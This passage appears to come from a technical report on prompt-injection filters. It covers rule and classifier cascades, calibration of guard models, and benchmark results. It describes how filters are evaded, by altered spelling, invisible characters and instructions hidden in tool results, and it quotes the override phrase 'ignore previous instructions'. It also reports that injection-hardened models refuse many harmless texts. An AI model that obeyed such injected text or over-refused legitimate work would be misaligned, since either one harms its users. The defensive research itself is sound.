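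Errors on harmless inputs may overlap much less than errors on attacks. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's open-source security framework for agents, which combines Prompt Guard 2 with AlignmentCheck, an LLM that reads an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that someone has hijacked its goal. AlignmentCheck isn't an input filter, but the pair used the same logic, flagging a run if either scanner fired.

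On recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, 17.6% of attacks succeeded with no defence. Prompt Guard 2 reduced this to 7.5%, AlignmentCheck to 2.9%, and the two together to 1.75%. If their misses had been independent, the combined rate would have been about 1.2%. The fall in completed tasks implies that Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 1.5% of successful harmless runs, AlignmentCheck 9.7%, and the two together 10.6%. The combined figure is close to the maximum of 11.2%, which would occur if they never wrongly flagged the same run.

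An operator with a limit on the total FPR should therefore set the classifier's threshold with the rules switched on. If the limit is 1% and the rules already flag 0.4% of benign inputs, the classifier can flag at most another 0.6%.

### A rule as a veto

```
if blocking_rule_matches(text):
    block
elif exempting_rule_matches(text):
    allow
elif score(text) >= threshold:
    block
else:
    allow
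```

A blocking veto, in which a rule match blocks the message before the classifier runs, has the same recall and false positive rate as running both and blocking if either fires. The veto saves time on matched messages, but the log then has no classifier scores for them, which makes the rule harder to evaluate later.

An exemption reduces both recall and FPR. If it covers 396 of the classifier's 3,960 false alarms and 4 of the 800 attacks it catches, the classifier's FPR falls from 4% to 3.6% and its recall from 80% to 79.6%. Recall could fall much further if attackers learned to imitate exempt text.

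A rule should block messages on its own only if a low classifier score wouldn't change the decision. In the invented traffic, 9.2% of messages that match the rule but have a low score are attacks. If a missed attack is as bad as 50 false blocks, the filter should block any message with more than about a 2% chance of being an attack, so a match should be enough. If a missed attack is only as bad as four false blocks, the threshold is 20%, and the filter should block matching messages with a high score but allow those with a low one.

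Xing and colleagues had to adjust their rules for this role because any match meant immediate rejection, and the original keywords missed few attacks but matched many harmless descriptions. They narrowed the keywords and raised the matching threshold, which left the rule stage with 97.7% precision but only 38.9% recall. Six of its detectors averaged 98.6% recall in separate tests, but each was tested on the kind of attack it was built for, so that average is a poor guide to the recall of the whole stage.

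### A cascade with a review band

```
if rule_matches(text):
    block
else:
    p = calibrated_score(text)
    if p < 0.01:
        allow
    elif p < 0.50:
        review
    else:
        block
```

The limits of 0.01 and 0.50 follow from treating a missed attack as 50 times as bad as a false block, and a review as half as bad as a false block. Meta's *Prompt Guard Scanner Tutorial* lists a separate decision for this middle case, "human in the loop required", alongside "allow" and "block".

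Recall and FPR now depend partly on the reviewer. Suppose the 3,588 messages that scored high but didn't match the rule all fall in the review band, and the reviewer blocks 90% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless messages among them. Counting the messages the rule blocks, the cascade then has a recall of 77.8% and an FPR of 1.2%. Blocking every message that either the rule or the classifier flags gave a recall of 82% and an FPR of 4.2%.

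The average delay is the sum of each stage's delay multiplied by the share of messages that reach it. The cascade would average about 183 milliseconds with a 44-millisecond classifier and the 3.9-second LLM judge that Lan and colleagues timed, but more than 96% of messages would wait 44 milliseconds or less. Chennabasappa and colleagues report a similar pattern for CodeShield, a two-stage scanner for LLM-written code. Its first stage takes about 60 milliseconds and settles 90% of cases. The second takes about 300 milliseconds, so the average is roughly 90 milliseconds.

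A cascade also changes what a calibrated score means. Across all the invented traffic, 16.8% of high-scoring messages are attacks, so a classifier calibrated on that traffic should return 0.168 for them. Once the rule has removed its matches, only 11.7% of the remaining high-scoring messages are attacks. If the gateway instead sent only the rule's matches to the classifier, 32% of the high-scoring messages would be attacks. Low scores would be even more misleading in that case, because 0.2% of low-scoring messages are attacks across all traffic, but 9.2% are among the matches.

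If rules remove the texts they match before the classifier runs, a calibration fitted on all texts will be wrong for those that remain. A base-rate correction can't fully fix this, because it multiplies the odds of an attack by the same factor at every score, while removing the matches reduces those odds by about a third for high scores but only a tenth for low ones. The engineer should instead run the earlier stages on the calibration texts, fit each later stage only on the texts that reach it, and refit those stages whenever the rules change.

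MCP-Guard's final stage is an LLM that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". If the answer is "unsure", the filter compares the neural detector's score with a threshold such as 0.45. Xing and colleagues present this stage as a way to reduce false positives, but with GPT-4o-mini, false positives rose from 17 to 40. This may be because the LLM received only the 60% of inputs that the first two stages had passed, so it could add blocks but not overturn any. The reported delay is close to what this arrangement would produce.

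*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies when to send an LLM's content-moderation verdicts to human reviewers. A fitted model estimates the probability that each verdict is right, and the system escalates the verdict if that probability is below a threshold. In the experiments, a review cost 0.64 times as much as an undetected error. If reviewers never make mistakes, review is therefore worthwhile when the verdict's probability of being right is below 0.36.

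Their cost formula counts the benefit of review twice, because it adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts that cost for each error caught. This moves the break-even point to 0.68, so a team that copied the formula would send too many cases to reviewers.

### A fused score

```
z = classifier_logit(text)
m = 1 if rule_matches(text) else 0
p = sigmoid(b0 + b1*z + b2*m + b3*z*m)
if p >= threshold:
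    block
else:
    allow
```

Here the rule match is one input to a logistic regression. The engineer fits the four coefficients on labelled texts, as in Platt scaling, which uses the same formula without the two terms containing m. A match then lowers the classifier score needed to block a text. If b1 is 0.8, b2 is 1.6 and b3 is zero, a match has the same effect as raising the classifier's logit by two.

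The threshold determines recall and FPR, as it does for a classifier alone. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if the fitted probabilities were exactly right, no other way of using the same two inputs could achieve higher recall at the same FPR. A real fit only approximates this. The classifier has to run on every message, so a rule match saves no time.

The model must learn how rule matches and classifier scores overlap. In the invented traffic, a rule match has a likelihood ratio of 40 and a high score has one of 20. With prior odds of 1 to 99, treating them as independent gives odds of 40 × 20 / 99, or about 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%, compared with 32% in the table.

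A calculation that treats the rule and the classifier as independent counts the same evidence twice. For example, a harmless question about the phrase "ignore previous instructions" matches the rule and gets a high classifier score because of the same words. Among messages that match the rule, 95% of attacks and 80% of harmless messages have high scores. Given a match, a high score therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

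The product term corrects for this overlap. With h = 1 for a high score and 0 for a low one, the table corresponds exactly to

logit p = −6.27 + 3.97m + 4.25h − 2.69mh.

For a message with a match and a high score, the formula gives 32%. Dropping the last term without refitting the others would give 88%.

The engineer has to calibrate the fused score as a whole, because adding a perfectly calibrated classifier score to a correctly measured likelihood ratio for the rule can still give badly wrong probabilities. A useful test is to draw separate reliability diagrams for messages with and without a rule match, since an overall average can hide errors in the small matched group.

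Fitting also requires enough matches. A rule that fires on 1% of harmless messages will match only about 50 in a set of 5,000, too few to estimate separate coefficients for dozens of signatures. Grouping related signatures reduces the number of coefficients. If a signature never matches a harmless calibration text, its coefficient can grow towards infinity unless the fit penalises large values.

Bachar and colleagues combined their signals with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, partly because the signals were correlated. They then converted its output to probabilities with a sigmoid or isotonic regression. This order is right because it calibrates the combined score.

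### Hand-set weights and shared scales

Some filters use hand-chosen weights, for example adding 0.3 to the classifier's score when a rule matches. The same 0.3 then represents a different amount of evidence depending on the starting score. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4, while raising it from 0.65 to 0.95 multiplies them by about 10. A score of 0.9 becomes 1.2, which isn't a valid probability.

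Changing the classifier also changes the effect of the weight. Shire and Kim found thresholds ranging from 0.01 to 0.904 for their five classifiers. At a threshold of 0.01, a match that adds 0.3 would block a message whatever the classifier's score. At 0.904, the message would also need a classifier score of at least 0.604.

ai-tool-guard's *Injection detection*, documentation for a small library that checks tool calls, avoids addition by taking the highest weight among the patterns that match. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions scores 0.9, a pattern for data theft scores 0.4, and any text over 5,000 characters scores at least 0.3. Taking the maximum prevents double counting, but two independent clues worth 0.4 each still give only 0.4. In an example configuration with a threshold of 0.7, neither the data-theft pattern nor the length check could trigger a block.

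Converting every detector's output to a range from 0 to 1 doesn't make the numbers comparable. A score of 0.8 from a calibrated classifier is a probability, but AWS's *Score definitions* lists 0.8 in Amazon Bedrock as the fifth of six severity levels, which measure how strongly a text matches a check. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection* describes a scale from 1 to 99 on which low numbers mean a likely attack. Reversing and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 would turn a score of 20 into 0.81, although Cloudflare says a 20 means only a moderate likelihood of attack.

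Even scores within one framework can mean different things. In Meta's *Prompt Regex Scanner Tutorial*, a message containing a credit card number scores 1.0 because it matches a pattern. In Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, Prompt Guard scores an obvious prompt injection at 0.95. Sorting messages by score would therefore rank the credit card message above the injection.

One remedy is to calibrate each detector on the same labelled texts. If the aim is only to compare detectors, the engineer can set each detector's threshold so that their false alarms do equal harm. Chennabasappa and colleagues did this when they compared Prompt Guard 2 with competing detectors, choosing thresholds that each reduced an agent's completed tasks by 3%.

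### Long documents

Many classifiers accept only a limited amount of text, so a filter may cut a long document into windows, score each one and keep the highest score. This is "block if either fires" applied to many pieces. With n independent windows and an FPR of F per window,

FPR per document = 1 − (1 − F)^n.

With 20 windows per document and a 0.5% FPR per window, about 9.5% of harmless documents trigger a false alarm if the windows' errors are independent. Windows from one document usually resemble each other, so the real rate may be lower, but it can't exceed 10%, the sum of the 20 windows' FPRs. To keep the document FPR at 0.5%, the FPR per window would have to be about 0.025%.

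Sheltron AI's *Sheltron Prompt Guard 68M* describes a classifier that reads input in windows of 1,024 tokens, each starting 768 tokens after the previous one. Twenty windows cover about 15,600 tokens. Because the windows overlap, any passage of up to about 250 tokens fits entirely within at least one of them. Without the overlap, a boundary could split an attack so that neither half looked suspicious. The delay grows with the number of windows, unless the hardware can process several at once.

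The highest calibrated probability among a document's windows isn't a calibrated probability for the whole document. If each of 20 independent windows has a 5% chance of containing an attack, the document has a 64% chance, but the maximum is still 5%. The maximum can also be too high if the calibration data were short prompts, where attacks were more common than in individual windows of a long document. An engineer can correct both errors by treating the maximum as a new raw score and calibrating it on whole documents, preferably with the number of windows as another input.

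### How five products combine their detectors

In LlamaFirewall, the developer chooses which scanners run on messages from users, tools and other sources. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* pairs Prompt Guard with the regex scanner for direct jailbreaks. The regex scanner returns only 1.0 or 0.0, so a fused model can use its result as m but shouldn't treat 1.0 as certainty.

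NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source library, has two checks based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* reports results for both. The first check flags long, predictable text. At its default threshold of 89.79, it detected 31% of jailbreaks with an FPR of 7.4%. The second flags text with a very unpredictable beginning or end, which is typical of attacks containing machine-optimised strings. It detected 49 of 50 such attacks with an FPR of 0.04%, but NVIDIA had set its threshold at the second-lowest value among those same 50, so the result doesn't show how well the check detects new attacks. If an operator uses both checks, nearly all the false positives will come from the first.

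A fixed formula isn't always faster than a classifier. These checks run a GPT-2 model, which took an average of 2.1 seconds in a Docker container on a CPU and 115 milliseconds on a GPU. The classifier in LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, took an average of 213 milliseconds on one CPU server and 7.7 milliseconds on an optimised GPU server, according to Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner*. The comparison is only rough because the hardware and text lengths differ.

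NeMo Guardrails also has a learned detector, a random forest. NVIDIA's *nemoguard jailbreak detect* says the model returns both a verdict and a probability, but the library's function returns only true or false, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.actions*. To use the probability in a fused score, an engineer has to call the model directly.

NeMo Guardrails fails open, allowing the request, if it can't reach a jailbreak detector, according to NVIDIA. For the classifier in the invented example, failing open during a 1% outage would lower recall from 80% to 79.2%. Failing closed, by blocking everything during the outage, would raise the FPR from 4% to about 5%.

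LLM Guard runs separate scanners, each with its own verdict and risk score. The example for its prompt-injection classifier uses a threshold of 0.5 and scores the whole text at once. The toolkit can also score sentences separately, which Protect AI says is more accurate but slower. However, if each sentence had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a 40-sentence email would have an 18% chance of at least one.

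A script in the documentation of Flowable, a workflow-software company, rejects a message based on LLM Guard's own verdict, then lists every scanner with a score above 0.5 as a cause. If an operator has set a different threshold for a scanner, the stated reason may be wrong.

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is a common interface to other developers' detectors. *Introducing any-guardrail* presents it as a way to try different models without handling each one's input and output formats. *Types*, part of its documentation, defines a single output format with an optional score, so an application can switch detectors without changing its code. The threshold may still need to change, because the interface doesn't put the scores on a common probability scale. For example, *Prompt Guard 2* defines the score for Meta's classifier as the model's own probability that a text is malicious, and the verdict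 as the more likely class.

Another page, *Taxonomy*, contrasts a plain verdict with "a calibrated risk value", but that value may be a judge's score out of ten, rescaled. Some detectors, such as PolyGuard, supply no score. PolyGuard's wrapper also blocks a text if it can't interpret the model's answer, according to *Poly Guard*.

| Product | How it combines detectors | Output | Documented calibration of attack scores |
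|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall | Flags if either scanner fires | Decision and score | None |
| NeMo Guardrails | Separate checks that the operator switches on | True or false | None |
| LLM Guard | Separate scanners, each with its own threshold | Verdict and risk score | None |
| MCP-Guard | Rules, neural detector, then LLM | Verdict, with a neural score as fallback | None |
| any-guardrail | Common interface; the application combines results | Verdict and optional score | None, despite the word "calibrated" |

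Sheltron AI publishes a calibration for its classifier, with separate settings for each file format. The sample code for the standard version uses temperature scaling. Sheltron AI reports precision, recall and F1 but no calibration error, so an operator would still have to check the probabilities on local traffic.

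## Benchmark tests with altered spelling and harmless look-alikes

How well a combination of rules and a classifier works depends on the recall and FPR of each part, which both change with the kind of text. Filters have particular trouble with attacks in disguised spelling and with hard-benign inputs, which are harmless texts that resemble attacks. PIDS-Bench, the benchmark by Shire and Kim, includes both.

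### How PIDS-Bench tests detectors

The benchmark has 35,000 prompts for training, choosing thresholds and standard testing, plus five special test sets. Every paraphrase or respelling of a prompt stays in the same split as the original, so the standard test contains no reworded copies of training examples. Shire and Kim then froze the files and published checksums, which would reveal any later change.

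They trained three of the seven detectors themselves: a logistic regression on words and word pairs, and two neural models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. Each kept the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data. The other four were existing models, which ran at their default settings: classifiers from Protect AI and deepset, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B. A small set of regular expressions served as a reference. To make the training runs comparable, the main results use a threshold of 0.5:

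| Detector | F1, standard test | Recall, altered spelling | FPR, hard-benign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.07 | Not reported | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.97 | 96.5% | 40.9% |
| DistilBERT | 0.98 | 98.8% | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa | 0.99 | 98.7% | 38.3% |
| Protect AI | 0.90 | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| deepset | 0.80 | 97.0% | 80.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.54 | 32.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.57 | 48.4% | 18.0% |

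The logistic regression, DistilBERT and DeBERTa had an advantage because their training data came from the same sources as the standard test. The table therefore doesn't show that they are better detectors than the other four.

### Attacks with altered spelling

The altered-spelling set contains 405 attacks with changed characters, including look-alike letters and invisible characters. DistilBERT and DeBERTa each missed about five of them, and the logistic regression missed 14. Prompt Guard 2 missed 274, but it also missed most of the attacks in the standard test, so altered spelling was not the main cause of its misses.

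Shire and Kim don't report how many of the 405 attacks the rules caught. All 405 also appear in the standard test, where the rules caught only about 72 attacks in total, so the rules' recall on this set can't exceed about 18%.

The trained detectors' high recall shows only that they can detect the kinds of alteration in their training data. The test set also contains no harmless text with unusual spelling. A detector that flagged every oddly spelled message would therefore score 100%, but it would also block customers who make typing mistakes or paste text from a badly scanned document.

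A fixed test set can't measure how a filter performs against an attacker who rewrites text in response to the filter's decisions, so recall may be lower in deployment than in testing.

### Detection before and after normalisation

PIDS-Bench doesn't compare detection with and without Unicode normalisation. The closest controlled comparison is for detectors of AI-written text, which are attacked with the same character changes. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine of these detectors on altered text, then cleaned the text and scored it again at the same thresholds. One detector wrongly labelled 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written when invisible characters were added, and 1.0% after cleaning. For text with look-alike letters, cleaning restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its original level.

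Detection recovered with a smaller, hand-picked look-alike table but not with the full Unicode table (UTS #39), even though the full table replaced 98.0% of the substituted characters and the smaller one only 61.8%. The full table also raised false alarms on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors, while the smaller table did so for none. A likely reason is that the full table also changes ordinary characters, such as "m" to "rn", which supports the advice not to pass skeletons to the classifier.

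Normalising the training data can be a mistake. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes another detector of AI-written text. Its developers at first cleaned both the training text and the text to be checked. They later stopped cleaning the training text, because doing so had removed the altered examples from which the model could learn. Those examples presumably help with disguises that the cleaning step misses.

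The same may well hold for prompt-injection classifiers, but these experiments don't establish it. A detector of AI-written text relies on statistical signs of authorship, which a few strange characters can easily disturb, whereas an injection classifier may still recognise an instruction from the unaltered words around a disguised word.

Unicode normalisation added less than 0.5% to the total processing time in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of instructions planted in web pages that an LLM retrieves. Removing suspicious web content added 3.1%.

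### Restoring words from context

A look-alike table replaces each character without regard to the surrounding word, so it fails when one symbol can stand for several letters. A model that takes the whole sentence as input can use context to choose among those letters.

*BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on sentences from emails that people had reported as Bitcoin scams. Scammers had altered 26,591 of the 325,580 sentences, and the researchers altered the rest artificially. The context-aware model, Character BERT, reads text one character at a time and learned from pairs of altered and correct sentences.

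| Method | Words correct, real scam sentences | Words correct, all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike table | 55.2% | 35.5% |
| Character recognition from images | 65.3% | 34.5% |
| Spell checker | 89.1% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% | 52.0% |
| Character BERT | 99.8% | 95.7% |

The 35.5% and 95.7% are the shares of all words in a sentence that were correct afterwards, including words that nobody had altered. The share of altered words that each method restored could be quite different. The measure also compares words position by position, so one extra or missing word can make all the later ones count as wrong. Lee and colleagues think this partly explains GPT-4o mini's low score. The model also refused to process about 13% of the texts because of their content, which is a drawback in a component meant to read malicious messages.

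The look-alike table did badly partly because it lacked many of the characters in the data. It came from research on deceptive domain names, so a table built for prompts might do better. However, no table that gives each symbol a single replacement can handle symbols with several possible meanings.

Character BERT needs suitable training data. When trained on only 1% of the sentences, it got 97.0% of words right on the real scams but only 56.3% on the full data set. Perhaps scammers reuse the same few disguises, while the artificial alterations vary more. A new disguise invented by an attacker would be closer to the full data set, where accuracy was lower.

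Its mistakes can also be misleading, as when it restored "brute" as "broke", a real word with a different meaning. A gateway could run signatures on the restored text, but should not send it to the LLM in place of what the user wrote. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether restoration improves the detection of scams or prompt injection, so its benefit to a filter is unknown.

None of these studies measures how many filtering errors normalisation causes in multilingual text. PIDS-Bench is entirely in English, and Lee and colleagues removed the non-English emails from their data. The Unicode standard shows that deleting joiners can change the meaning of a Persian word, but not how often this would make a filter block a harmless message or miss an attack.

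### Harmless questions about security

Shire and Kim built the hard-benign set from 872 prompts selected by topic from public collections and 600 they wrote themselves. The prompts discuss subjects such as system prompts and security without trying to override any instructions. Two people independently judged whether the prompts in a sample of 200 were harmless, and they agreed on 199. One checker thought three were not clearly harmless, which is far too few to explain the false alarms.

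DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in the standard test but 38% of the hard-benign ones. Its false-positive rate was 31% on the public prompts and 48% on those the researchers had written. The logistic regression gave an attack probability of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking, so a filter with that classifier would block a developer's request for help making an application safer.

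The logistic regression has a weight for each word, so its errors are easy to trace. "Disregard", "system", "instructions" and "hidden" were among the words weighted most heavily towards classifying a prompt as an attack. Words about overriding instructions appeared in 23% of the public hard-benign prompts, and words about systems, tools or context appeared in 39%.

The rules had the same weakness. They flagged none of the 1,848 harmless texts in the standard test but 337 of the 1,472 hard-benign inputs, an FPR of 22.9%. Their recall on real attacks was 3.5%, so on a website about AI security, a match could be evidence that a message is harmless.

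Blocking a message whenever either the rules or DeBERTa flagged it would increase false positives on the hard-benign set, where the combined FPR would be between 38% and 61%, depending on how much their errors overlap. The rules could add little recall, because DeBERTa can already catch 98.4% of the attacks in the standard test at an FPR of 1% on that test's harmless texts. These rules are therefore not worth adding, though a better set might be.

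### No threshold solved the problem

Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for all their trained detectors, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the standard test and an FPR of at most 0.10 on hard-benign inputs. No threshold met both targets in any of the five training runs. With F1 held at 0.95 or above, the lowest FPR on the public prompts averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the logistic regression. The lowest FPR in any single run was 12.3%.

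In one DeBERTa run, 63% of the hard-benign inputs scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more, so a small change in the threshold would have prevented few false alarms. To prevent most of them, an operator would have to raise the threshold so far that the filter also missed many real attacks. DistilBERT, for example, could meet the 10% limit only with a recall of 78.9% on the standard test. Even that required choosing the threshold using the hard-benign labels, which an operator would not have for live traffic.

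### Better calibration, the same false alarms

Both neural models were overconfident, so Shire and Kim fitted a temperature to each on the validation data.

| Measure | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0114 | 0.0052 | 0.0114 | 0.0049 |
| Brier score | 0.0116 | 0.0108 | 0.0153 | 0.0148 |
| Hard-benign FPR | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

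The average temperatures were 2.02 for DeBERTa and 1.82 for DistilBERT. Scaling roughly halved the ECE but changed no decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

This result follows mathematically, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5. Other thresholds wouldn't help either, since scaling ranks the inputs in the same order and the search over raw thresholds had found none that met both targets.

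Platt scaling with a large enough negative offset can move such high scores back across the boundary, but this is the same as raising the threshold. Shire and Kim therefore go slightly too far when they say that no monotonic transform can do so.

The low ECE also doesn't show how wrong the probabilities are for hard-benign inputs. In the DeBERTa run where 32% of those inputs scored at least 0.9, their average score must have been at least 0.29, although almost none were attacks. A temperature of 2.02 lowers a score of 0.9 to about 0.75, so the average would still be at least 0.24. An operator whose users often ask about security can't rely on an ECE measured on ordinary prompts.

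### Training on harmless look-alikes

Retraining might separate hard-benign inputs from attacks if calibration can't. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security language to the training data and retrained the neural models. On the prompts written by the researchers, DeBERTa's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, and DistilBERT's from 48.4% to 1.2%. On the public prompts, DeBERTa's FPR fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT's fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but the change varied too much between training runs to be conclusive.

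The added examples resembled the researchers' own prompts much more than the public prompts. A team that tested only on its own examples would conclude that it had solved the problem. Adding 100, 200 or 300 prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference on the public set. Shire and Kim didn't try adding prompts from the public collections, which would be the obvious next step.

Phrasing explains part of the remaining error. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that were phrased like instructions, such as requests to play a role, but only 25% of the others. The prompt's source still mattered after the researchers accounted for phrasing.

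### Trigger words and NotInject

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) studied a narrower cause of false alarms, namely single words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". They listed candidate words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, then used an LLM and three human reviewers to narrow the list to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o mini then wrote harmless sentences containing them. The test set, NotInject, has 339 sentences, of which 113 contain one trigger word, 113 contain two and 113 contain three.

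NotInject contains no attacks, so Li and Liu measured recall on separate test sets.

| Model | FPR on NotInject | Recall on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

A low false-positive rate on NotInject means little on its own, since a model that never flagged anything would score 0%. Llama Guard 3 scored close to 0% but missed almost three-quarters of the attacks.

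Li and Liu trained their own model, InjecGuard, then tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens, then retrained the model from scratch with the sentences added to its training data.

Retraining from scratch reduced the FPR on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7% and raised recall from 76.0% to 77.4%. Further training of the existing model reduced the FPR only to 31.9%. Adding attacks in formats such as email and JSON had earlier made the bias worse, raising the FPR from 24.8% to 35.7%, although it also raised recall from 70.2% to 76.0%.

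The improvement may not extend to other harmless text, because GPT-4o mini wrote both the corrective sentences and NotInject, apparently from the same instructions. Shire and Kim found the same pattern on a larger scale, with large gains on prompts that resembled the added examples and little change elsewhere.

Training an LLM itself to resist injection can produce a similar bias. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), models trained with StruQ refused about 70% of harmless texts that contained trigger words, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. Models trained with SecAlign, another method, refused 3% to 7% of such texts on general subjects but 45% to 65% of those about security. These figures are rough because the test included only 61 harmless texts.

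Some recent safety models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its own model, LLaDA-Guard. Llama Guard 4's FPR was zero with one or two trigger words and 2.7% with three. Granite's FPR rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. These are general safety models, so despite raising few false alarms, they may detect prompt injection poorly, as Llama Guard 3 does.

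### PIGuard on tool results

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, published the InjecGuard detector under a new name. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that InjecGuard and PIGuard returned identical scores on every input tested. It then evaluated PIGuard and 14 other detectors on the results that tools return to agents.

PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results from AgentDojo and 11.0% of those from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. One false alarm, a message confirming a password change, scored 1.00. The message contained no instruction and none of the usual trigger words, so removing trigger-word bias would not have prevented this error.

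The detection results varied even more. With its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code answers, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though none of the attack strings in the BIPIA test.

Training on an attack's wording was not enough for PIGuard to detect it reliably in tool results. PIGuard was trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those instructions and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. The Horizon-Labs detector, which performed best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on agent-style inputs, and an audit found no copies of the test attacks in its agent-related training sources. At a 1% false-positive rate,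 it caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench.

Format alone can also cause false alarms. When Shire and Kim wrapped a sample of hard-benign prompts in JSON, a common format for tool results, their DeBERTa model flagged 72% of them. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, removing the field names from harmless AgentDojo results reduced PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% at its default threshold, and its recall barely changed. An operator could make that change without retraining. At a 1% FPR, however, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the attacks.

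## Experiments on the calibration of guard models

Shire and Kim roughly halved the calibration error of their classifiers with temperature scaling, using calibration and test texts from the same sources. An operator who installs a released guard model seldom has calibration texts from the same sources as the inputs it will filter. Experiments on such models show that a temperature or Platt curve fitted to one set of texts often gives wrong probabilities on another.

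### Overconfidence in the guard models of 2024

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve data sets. Six can classify user prompts, and the other three classify only an LLM's responses. For prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE, at 14.4%, and the original Llama Guard had the highest, at 28.5%. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. The study is still useful because it tested the same models on many kinds of text and found that their calibration varied widely. For example, WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

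Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%. On the Aegis data set, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.4% of safe prompts but missed 43.3% of unsafe ones. With errors like these, overconfidence means that the filter labels harmful prompts as safe with high confidence.

Overconfidence explains only part of the miscalibration, however. On 239 prompts from HarmBench, all of them harmful, the original Llama Guard missed 49.8% and had an ECE of 68.1%. The misses could have added at most 49.8 points to the ECE, even if the model had been fully confident in every one. At least 18.3 points must therefore come from the correct verdicts, whose average confidence can't have been above about 64%. This means the model was underconfident when it was right as well as overconfident when it was wrong. Raising the temperature would reduce the overconfidence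 but worsen the underconfidence, and temperature scaling lowered the ECE only to 66.7%.

Jailbreaks made calibration worse. On HarmBench prompts rewritten by various attack methods, the average ECE of the six models was 50.8%. WildGuard detected these attacks well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was still 34.9%.

### Carrying a correction to new data

Liu and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe ones resemble unsafe ones, and applied that temperature to every other data set. They also tried contextual calibration, using a single space as the content-free text.

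| Model | Average prompt ECE, uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |

The averages overstate the benefit of temperature scaling because they include XSTest itself. Llama Guard's ECE on XSTest fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, but its average ECE over the other six data sets fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%.

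A small set of relevant texts worked much better than XSTest. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training set reduced Llama Guard's ECE on the WildGuardMix test prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while one fitted on XSTest reduced it only to 26.0%. For Llama Guard 3, the ECE fell from 20.5% to 16.4% with the WildGuardMix examples and to 20.4% with XSTest. An engineer with time to label a hundred texts should therefore take them from the filter's own traffic, even if a larger public set is available.

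Contextual calibration helped five of the six models, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but it can also bias a model towards calling prompts unsafe, as it did with WildGuard. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies the odds that any prompt is unsafe by 0.995/0.005, or 199. On the two data sets with only harmful prompts, this made WildGuard look almost perfectly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.2% and 0.1%. On OpenAI Moderation, where 69% of the prompts are safe, the ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. An operator whose users mostly send safe prompts would see a result closer to the one on OpenAI Moderation.

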